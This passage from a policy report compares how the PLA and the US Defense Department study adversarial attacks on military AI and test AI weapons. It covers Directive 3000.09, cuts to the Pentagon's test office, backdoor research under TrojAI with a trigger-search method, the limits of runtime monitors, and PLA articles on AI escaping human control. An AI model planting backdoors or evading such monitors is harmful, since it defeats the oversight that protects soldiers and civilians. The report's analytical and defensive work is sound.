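The number of papers counted as military research depends heavily on the authors' addresses. For example, *Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*, a survey from January 2026 by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, lists eight authors at six institutions. Six are at ordinary universities. The other two give the State Key Laboratory of Mathematical Engineering and Advanced Computing in Zhengzhou as their address, with no mention of the PLA. The PLA's Information Engineering University is in the same city, so a careful researcher would check whether the laboratory belongs to it.

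If the researcher relies on the printed address, the survey counts as civilian. If the researcher classes the laboratory as military, the military's credit depends on the counting method. The Observatory credits a full paper to every organisation with at least one author, so the military would get one paper. ASPI divides each paper equally among its authors, so the military would get a quarter of a paper.

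The survey contains little of military interest. Its examples include an altered stop sign and a model turtle that a network mistakes for a rifle, and a long section covers hiding messages in pictures and protecting images with watermarks. A count based on affiliation would, however, miss Fudan University's work on hiding ships from radar detectors, which has an obvious military use but no military co-author. It would include the camouflage pattern from the Academy of Military Science, although that was tested on a toy car.

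### What the open literature leaves out

Classified research is missing from both organisations' data, and the Observatory warns that some military work may never be written up. This could make trends in the count misleading. If NUDT flew its radar reflectors on real vehicles and they worked, it might stop publishing on the subject, and the count would fall just as the research became more useful to the PLA. Failed tests are also likely to be missing, because a unit has little to gain from describing a recogniser it rejected.

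Companies that sell to the PLA may publish nothing, or publish as civilians. In their study of award notices, McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts. Almost three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than the state companies or the research institutions did. Some of the universities that won contracts had no well-documented defence ties. A list of military-linked institutions based on known ties would leave out many of these suppliers.

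Other habits make the published total too large. ASPI notes that academics often have to publish several papers a year to advance their careers, and that they may cite people they know. Counting only highly cited papers removes many of the extra papers but doesn't correct for academics citing people they know. Attacks on MSTAR are a convenient subject for someone who needs another paper, because the images are free and the experiment needs only a computer, not a radar, aircraft or tank.

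## How the PLA and the US Department of Defense seek assurance

The number of papers on deceiving AI doesn't show whether a weapon must withstand deception before troops receive it, because that depends on military rules. The American rules are much easier to obtain than the Chinese ones, but this difference doesn't show that the PLA lacks such rules or that the Pentagon follows its own.

| Point | United States | China: public | China: only proposed, or unknown |
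| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | Five military AI principles from 2020 | Civilian ethical norms of 2021; four adjectives in a UN paper on weapons | Unknown whether the PLA has its own list |
| Binding rules | Directive 3000.09, for weapons with autonomous functions | Regulations of 2022 on testing and 2025 on development, for equipment in general | Unknown what internal rules exist for AI weapons |
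| Who tests | The armed services, with a central office overseeing major programmes | The PLA, as the customer | Proposed: special test ranges and standard datasets |
| Independence | The central office reports to the defence secretary and Congress | The PLA, not the supplier, has the final decision | Unknown whether testers can overrule the service that wants the weapon |
| Adversarial testing | The directive requires resistance to attacks and spoofing | A learned society's standard includes jamming | Proposed: a rating of how vulnerable AI systems are. Unknown whether a weapon must pass one |
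| Updates | New tests after changes, and sometimes new approval | Assessment continues in ordinary units | Proposed: testing throughout a system's life. Unknown whether retraining triggers a trial |
| What outsiders can see | The directive and outside audits, but few test results | Summaries of regulations, some standards, journal articles | Unknown: test results and internal standards |

### The American principles and Directive 3000.09

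In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These overlap considerably with the terms Chinese researchers use for trustworthy AI. "Traceable" is close to explainable, and "governable" means that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. "Reliable" includes testing the system throughout its life, but none of the five principles sets a score the system must reach to pass.

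The Department of Defense conveys the principles to weapon designers through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which restates them in full. It first issued the directive in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026.

The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", enemies who change their methods in response to the weapon. Designers must make any AI in the weapon resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only operator-selected targets don't need this approval, nor do some supervised defensive systems, such as one that shoots down missiles approaching a base.

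The directive contains no minimum recognition rate or maximum failure rate, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing such thresholds. Minimising failures means cutting unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than reducing risk as far as possible, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools and any AI that isn't part of a weapon system. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters could therefore fall outside the directive, even if it influences far more strikes than one armed drone.

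The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. Congress tightened this slightly in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons in unclassified form (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

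China's public rules on testing and developing equipment apply to weapons in general, and their official summaries don't mention trained models. The PLA may well have internal instructions that do, and these can bind officers just as firmly as published rules. Publishing a rule mainly helps people outside the PLA, who can compare it with what the PLA does.

### The cuts to the operational test office

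The American military services test the weapons they want to buy, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees operational tests of major weapons. Under the directive, it also oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether those on its oversight list have met the standards.

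The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, shows how far the office shrank. Its table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Each civilian post therefore covered about

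265/89 ≈ 3.0 programmes before the cut, and 173/30 ≈ 5.8 just after it.

With 45 posts, the figure is 3.8. It appears to have recovered only because the office now oversees about a third fewer programmes. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

More details appear in a letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. The letter is a political document that calls the cuts a "purge", but most of its facts come from the GAO audit. It gives the earlier number of civilian posts as 126, not 89, perhaps because the two figures count different things. Staff lost access to the central store of test data for about two months. The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had given it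 more equal standing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. A general may find it easier to ignore a critical report from a junior official.

Some weapons bypass the office altogether by using the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and quick purchases. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route were on the oversight list. The letter cites concerns in the GAO audit that the services may be using the route to avoid operational testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the route lies outside the office's formal mandate, and that the office missed a deadline for telling Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

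The PLA's rules separate the tester from the supplier, which removes one conflict of interest. They don't show how the PLA handles the conflict that the American office was meant to address, between testers and a service that badly wants its new weapon. The PLA holds people responsible for equipment for life, which could make testers stricter but could also give someone who approved a bad recogniser a strong reason to hide the mistake.

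Some public sources on both countries have recently gone offline. The PLA's procurement notices from 2023 and 2024 have disappeared from the internet. According to the letter, the Pentagon had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026. Older copies of both survive elsewhere, but the removals make later changes harder to follow.

### Research on attacks and backdoors

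A rule that AI must resist attacks is of little use if testers can't measure resistance. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Its teams studied why attacks work, developed defences and released free tools. One of these, Armory, runs many attacks against a model under the same conditions, so that testers can compare defences fairly. In NUDT's radar experiments, training a recogniser on simulated reflectors made it more vulnerable to the PGD attack, which shows why testers should use a range of attacks.

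TrojAI, which began around the same time, deals with backdoors. It belongs to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, not to the Pentagon. Research teams write programs that inspect trained models for backdoors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology scores the programs on a mixture of clean and sabotaged models.

One way to find a backdoor is to calculate, for each class, the smallest patch that makes a model assign almost any image to that class. Suppose a recogniser has ten classes, and nine need a patch of about 400 pixels while "truck" needs only 20. The small patch may be a planted trigger, or it may exploit a natural weakness of the model. The search could also miss a trigger that doesn't look like a patch.

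DARPA's later SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks complete battlefield systems, using physical objects, electronic warfare and hacking as well as altered images. These attacks are closer to what an army faces in the field than those in most published Chinese or American radar research.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, explains why testing alone can't assure an AI system. The committee thought attackers would most likely reach a system's AI through its software and networks, so it treated ordinary cyber defence as the first line of protection. It also warned that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data.

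The committee judged it intractable to test for every possible backdoor trigger. It recommended making sabotage harder and adding a monitor that checks the model for signs of failure during use. Testers can then plant their own backdoor, trigger it, and check that the monitor detects it. This test is achievable, but a monitor on a drone can't check the model's labels against what the vehicles below really are. It can look only for indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the mix of labels, which a single tank labelled as a truck would hardly affect.

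These programmes and recommendations make better tests possible, but they don't require weapons to pass them. The same is true of NUDT's reflector attacks and the PLA Army Research Institute's vulnerability rating. PLA test teams may already use both in secret, and a published research programme doesn't show that American testers routinely use its tools.

### The American push for speed in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. In his memo, Hegseth tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". He also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that aren't set by law.

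Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law. On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of it, including the testing section, which the directive's own waiver clause doesn't cover. The memo doesn't mention the directive, though, and the board's power to waive parts of it doesn't show that it has done so. The memo doesn't repeal the five principles, but it orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. That order appears under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism" in responsible AI.

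The memo also requires that suppliers' latest models be available to the forces within 30 days of public release. This is less reckless for a language model than for a missile, because a computer can run thousands of test questions through a model in a day. But 30 days leaves little time to find out how staff officers behave when the model is wrong.

In March, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called for proposals for a system that could evaluate new models as they come out. Peck reported in Military Times that the system should work with any supplier's model, compare people and AI working separately and together, and simulate failing networks. It should also attack the models automatically, including with adversarial prompts. The mention of prompts suggests the agencies were thinking mainly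 of language models.

Other new rules require more checking. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Before deploying an AI capability, its owners must verify that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and they must keep monitoring those benchmarks while it is in use. A person must approve AI-written changes to functions that affect safety or security. The instruction leaves each part of the department to work out the risks and safeguards for its own uses.

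Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, due in June 2027, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. A targeting program with 40 expert users would fall below that limit, even though it could be among the Pentagon's most dangerous systems.

A Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would go further by writing the directive's review process into law and setting criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. The draft makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but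 the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive itself. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House bill, which the full chamber had passed by mid-October, with the Senate committee's text. The two chambers still had to agree on a final law at that point.

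### Chinese studies of American testing

Chinese specialists follow American testing reform in detail. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Research on US Military Test and Evaluation as a Continuum*, describe an American plan to replace separate testing stages with one continuous process, in which digital models carry evidence from each test to the next. (They aren't the Yang and Zhang of the air-combat program.) They link the plan to the difficulty of testing AI and autonomous systems, work out what it would require, and draw lessons for the digital transformation of weapons testing.

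An earlier article from a PLA unit, Wang Zhi's 2019 study of operational trials of electronic warfare equipment, also examined foreign practice and drew lessons from it.

These articles are good evidence that Chinese testers look abroad for ideas, but weaker evidence that the PLA has adopted any. The Chinese proposals for digital twins and linked real and simulated battlefields resemble the American plan, but engineers in both countries face the same shortage of live trials and could have arrived at similar answers separately. A PLA standard that repeated an American definition or test procedure would be much stronger evidence of borrowing.

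The Pentagon hasn't fully carried out its own plan, so the PLA could conceivably put it into practice first. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds with digital twins, and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, it had addressed none of the 13 by August 2026.

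### One drone and one software update

Suppose both armies have a drone with a recogniser that finds armoured vehicles in radar images. The recogniser works well in open country but badly in woodland. After the drone has been in service for six months, the developers retrain the recogniser on new woodland images, which changes all its weights. The airframe, the radar and the rest of the software stay the same.

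Under Directive 3000.09, the consequences depend on what the drone carries and who selects the target.

| Version of the drone | New tests under the directive? | New senior approval? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unarmed scout | No, the directive doesn't apply | No |
| Armed, and an operator selects each target | Yes | No |
| Armed, and it selects its own targets | Yes | Only if the change goes substantially beyond the earlier approval |

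The directive draws a strict line between the last two versions. Picking out one tank on a screen counts as selecting a target, but telling the drone to attack any tank of a certain model does not, because the directive doesn't accept a type of vehicle as a specific target group.

For both armed versions, changes made after the initial operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a duty to retest when the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. The directive covers more kinds of change than that, but is vaguer about how much testing they need. It requires automated testing tools whenever feasible and leaves the operational test office to direct any further testing. It doesn't make clear whether recognising tanks correctly is a "critical safety feature".

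The developers might reasonably argue that the third version needs no new approval, since they changed the training images and not the algorithm. It is unclear under the directive whether new weights count as a new algorithm. But a substantial change in the intended operating environment can also require approval, so sending the drone into woodland for the first time might trigger a review even if the retraining alone did not.

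The unarmed scout isn't free of rules, because the September instruction on software appears to cover it. Its owners would have to verify the benchmarks before deployment, but a benchmark can improve while the recogniser gets worse at something important. Take a test set of 1,000 images, 150 of them in woodland and 50 in snow. Retraining raises accuracy in woodland from 40% to 70% and lowers it in snow from 80% to 40%, with no change elsewhere. The number of correct answers changes by

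150 × 0.30 − 50 × 0.40 = +25.

The drone's overall accuracy rises by 2.5 percentage points, but in snowy mountains it is right only half as often as before. A minimum score for each kind of terrain would reveal the drop. Robert Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues for benchmarks tied to each mission and testing throughout a system's life, and calls a single check before deployment dangerously insufficient. Callahan works for Scale AI, which evaluates models and would benefit from such a policy, but the snow example supports the argument.

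The Americans might not actually run these tests. The armed drone might be a middle-tier purchase that the test office doesn't oversee, or the office might have nobody left who understands radar recognition. The directive's testing section would still apply, but the service that wants the update would largely be checking its own work.

For the Chinese drone, the public rules don't distinguish between the three versions. The PLA's in-service assessment might reveal the problem with snow, but only after units had received the update. The military software standard GJB 5000B rates suppliers, so it doesn't determine whether this recogniser must be retested on the range. A test team could use the 2025 standard from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, which requires the test range to include woods, but it isn't a military standard.

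Official summaries of the 2022 testing regulation and the 2025 regulation on development don't show whether retraining a model counts as a modification, who decides, or whether a new performance or operational trial must follow. The full rules may cover all of this, perhaps more strictly than the American directive does. To find out, an outsider would need the PLA's internal instructions or the test records of a unit that had received a retrained model.

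## Whether the research reflects safety concern or battlefield effectiveness

Surveys of what PLA researchers write about AI failures support different conclusions about their motives. The researchers may fear harm, such as accidental wars and civilian deaths. They may mainly fear losing, and object to an unreliable weapon only because it could fail in combat. It may also be impossible to separate the two motives, since a weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus could kill civilians and would be of little use in battle.

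### Evidence that the authors fear harm

In the 59 articles on obstacles to military AI, Bresnick found worries about escalation, civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, contrary to some American accounts of Chinese thinking. Bresnick makes the case more strongly in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024), reporting that almost every paper that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. NUDT researchers wrote that military AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Other authors feared that countries racing for an advantage would field AI before testing it properly, and that a malfunction could then set off dangerous escalation.

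These warnings are more significant because they contradict PLA theory. Chinese military theorists have generally held that Beijing can manage a crisis and benefit from it, and official guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as a useful political tool.

China's concern about AI making crises uncontrollable may also reflect self-interest. If Beijing uses crises to put pressure on its rivals, a technology that makes them uncontrollable takes away an advantage. Much of the worry about "strategic stability" also concerns China's own missiles. Richter, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in 2025, cites a 2021 *PLA Daily* article warning that drone swarms could threaten China's ability to strike back in a nuclear war.

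Worry about civilian deaths would be better evidence of concern for others, but there is much less of it. In discussing trust, Bresnick cites one article on AI's inability to tell combatants from civilians. Elsewhere, Bresnick mentions the difficulty of telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters, but as a shortcoming of sensors. That difficulty also limits battlefield effectiveness, since a missile that hits a civilian ship has missed its military target.

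Not all the authors expect AI to be destabilising. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars whom Bresnick cites, argued in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020) that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers without upsetting nuclear stability.

### Evidence that they fear losing

The best evidence on this question comes from Wang and colleagues at RAND, who reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. Most of the research was about improving the "kill chain" (杀伤链), the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Researchers worked on detecting, classifying and tracking targets, guiding missiles, and predicting what enemy drones will do.

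*PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on the same theme. Two writers from an air defence brigade described a system similar to a ride-hailing app. It posts a list of targets, and software assigns each to a weapon and completes the strike by itself.

Wang and colleagues at RAND also found warnings, but mostly about mistakes that would hurt the PLA. Enemies might deceive its AI with fake signals, maps and videos. Officers might end up in "information cocoons", where they miss intelligence or options that the software didn't select. The team found little about escalation, political instability, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or AI acting outside human control, an absence they call "almost equally striking".

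Recent statements from the top of the PLA also point to battlefield effectiveness as the priority. In July 2026 Xi told the Politburo that combat capability remains the ultimate objective and testing criterion for military modernization (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The following month the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a Bloomberg story carried by InternetUA (2026).

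However, Wang and colleagues say they can't tell why the subjects are missing, and they don't conclude that PLA researchers are indifferent to harm. They offer three possible reasons. The researchers may not be interested or may not appreciate the risks. They may discuss sensitive subjects only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may leave some of these problems to civilian specialists. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) gives some support to the last explanation by reporting that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers describe.

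The design of the RAND study also limits what its silences can prove:

- The team built its list of journals by snowballing, which means adding titles as the search went on. It also checked all the journal articles by staff at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science. It could still have missed whole areas of research.
- Many journals don't put full texts online, so the team sometimes had only an abstract or summary. An abstract seldom has room for a warning that the authors left to their last page.
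- The team found news articles with keyword searches, but doesn't list the keywords.
- It couldn't judge which articles matter most, because such recent papers have few citations, or how closely the research matches what PLA units do.
- It covered only 19 months, so it may have missed subjects that PLA researchers dealt with earlier.

The team also set out to study kill chains and logistics. It argues, somewhat circularly, that its journals are representative because their contents match the PLA's stated aim of improving kill chains.

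### The case that safety and effectiveness are inseparable

Bresnick's findings also support this view. Soldiers may not use a system they distrust, and most of the experts who discuss AI's shortcomings question whether armies can yet use it "responsibly and effectively". Bresnick doesn't try to separate responsible use from effective use. The two concerns overlap most clearly in friendly fire, which both kills people and loses battles.

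Suppose a drone unit is hunting 20 missile launchers among 80 civilian lorries, and its recogniser leads it to attack 18 launchers and 8 lorries. A better recogniser would still find the 18 launchers but mistake only one lorry for a launcher. Everyone would want the better one, even a commander who cares nothing for the drivers, because each attack on a lorry wastes a missile. NUDT's work on radar clutter and its larger image collection are meant to bring improvements of this kind, so they are almost no evidence of the researchers' motives.

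Now suppose nobody can improve the recogniser, but the unit can set it to attack only when it is very confident. It then attacks 12 launchers and one lorry. If missiles are scarce, the commander may still prefer this setting, because it uses 13 missiles instead of 26. If missiles are plentiful, giving up six launchers to spare seven lorries makes sense mainly to someone who cares about the drivers. Safety and effectiveness therefore often favour the same choice, but not when caution means sparing launchers that the unit has enough missiles to attack.

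### Why the surveys differ

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all the articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, and his work is a useful check on the two American studies.

| Survey | Period | Texts | How the texts were chosen | Escalation and loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | 59 journal articles | Search terms including "deterrence" and "strategic stability" | Prominent |
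| Takagi | 2023 | About 370 newspaper articles, 132 of them on military AI | Every article on military theory | In many articles, but not counted |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | More than 100 journal and news articles | Mostly engineering journals, and keyword searches of news | Little |

Bresnick's search terms, which favoured articles on nuclear strategy, explain only part of the difference. Takagi used no such filter and still found warnings about weapons going out of control, unintended first strikes and the killing of innocent people.

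**Journals and authors** probably matter more. All 16 of RAND's journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*. Many of the warnings about escalation in Bresnick's study come from international relations journals, which aren't on RAND's list. Neither is NUDT's 国防科技, the journal with the most articles in Bresnick's sample. Engineers writing about how drones keep formation have little reason to bring up nuclear war, whatever their views on it. Still, one of RAND's journals published an article in 2022 on AI in American and Russian nuclear forces, which Bresnick cites on the danger of unexplainable AI in nuclear command.

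The dates of the sources may also matter. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes Chinese fears of nuclear escalation as current, but most of the Chinese articles cited for the risks date from 2019 to 2022. Civilian scholars, including Ding and Jiang (2025), have continued to write about the subject. Military authors may have moved on to putting AI into service and left civilians to write about the larger dangers.

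Censorship explains the pattern less well. Censors have the most reason to remove admissions that the PLA is weak, but Wang and colleagues found many of these, including complaints that data is scarce and that officers know too little about AI. They found far fewer warnings about escalation, which would embarrass the PLA less. A rule that confined discussion of nuclear matters to internal journals would explain this better than ordinary censorship.

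### Questions that could separate the motives

A better test than counting subjects is whether the authors would accept a slower or less lethal system to lower the risk to civilians. In the launcher example, this means choosing the cautious setting even when missiles are cheap. A call for "more accurate" weapons doesn't count, because it involves no sacrifice.

Research on harms that don't affect the PLA itself would be another sign of safety concern. Friendly fire and unwanted wars hurt the PLA too, so research on them could reflect either motive. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study by the American research organisation CNA, found that Chinese writers worried that AI and autonomy could make people numb to killing, which an army interested only in winning would have little reason to mind.

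A paper that proposes limits on the use of military AI, rather than ways to improve its performance, may also reflect safety concern, but only if the limits would bind the PLA itself. Wang and colleagues report that in February 2025 an official PLA social media account criticized Google for loosening its restrictions on military AI and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". A restriction on Google would not constrain the PLA and might help it.

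### Applying the questions to *PLA Daily*

The article translated as *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* appeared in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025, within the period RAND studied. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote the article. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

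Rong and Hu discuss several of the dangers that Wang and colleagues found largely missing. They write that AGI could make striking first the best defence and so increase the risk of war, that countries behind in technology may field immature weapons, and that people may be unable to supervise a machine more intelligent than they are. They also mention an American wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

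They come unusually close to saying clearly whether they would give up effectiveness for safety. They ask whether AGI should have the authority to fire weapons, and admit that without it "the deterrent effect will be greatly diminished". Later they insist that AI must stay under human control. Together, these passages suggest they would accept a weaker deterrent, though they don't say how much weaker. Their reasons are that people may misuse AI on impulse and that AI will never be free of bias. They don't mention sparing civilians as a reason, and they expect even a war without bloodshed to cause substantial "collateral damage".

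They do ask whether small and weak nations would still have a chance in such wars, but they give this harm to others only one sentence. Most of the other dangers they fear, such as losing control of a superior intelligence, would affect the PLA as well as everyone else.

Rong and Hu want human oversight and AI "aligned" to human values, but they name no weapon that the PLA should do without, and they close by urging readers to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. The article is good evidence that fear of harm exists near the top of the PLA's academic world, but weak evidence that many people there share it, because the translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing.

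Another *PLA Daily* article from around the same time proposed that people plan and AI execute, with final decisions reserved for commanders, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). This limits how AI is used, and waiting for a commander takes time. But the article's reasons included AI's lack of originality and the errors of "black box" systems, so a commander who cared only about winning could agree with all of it.

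A July 2025 article on humanoid robots by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang (the newspaper didn't give their affiliations) gives more weight to civilians. According to Dang's *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*, they warned that widespread use of such robots could lead to "indiscriminate killings" and accidental deaths, which would inevitably bring "legal charges and moral condemnation". The harm falls on civilians, but they also point out the consequences for the army, so the article only partly passes the test of studying harms that don't hurt the PLA.

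They called for ethical and legal research. A news story reposted on a blog as *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops* (2025) adds that they wanted robots designed to suspend and limit excessive force. If that second-hand account is right, they wanted less lethal machines, which is better evidence of concern for civilians than anything in the article on AGI. The newspaper remained enthusiastic about the robots after the warning, and in August 2026 it called for faster work on them, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechSpot (2026).

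He Jie and three co-authors make preventing a major human catastrophe the minimum requirement for military AI in *人工智能应用于军事的伦理问题* (2024). They also want to close gaps in accountability and encourage international discussion. They start from harm to people in general, not the PLA's chances of winning. All four work at Dalian Medical University, which fits RAND's suggestion that the PLA may leave such questions to people outside the military.
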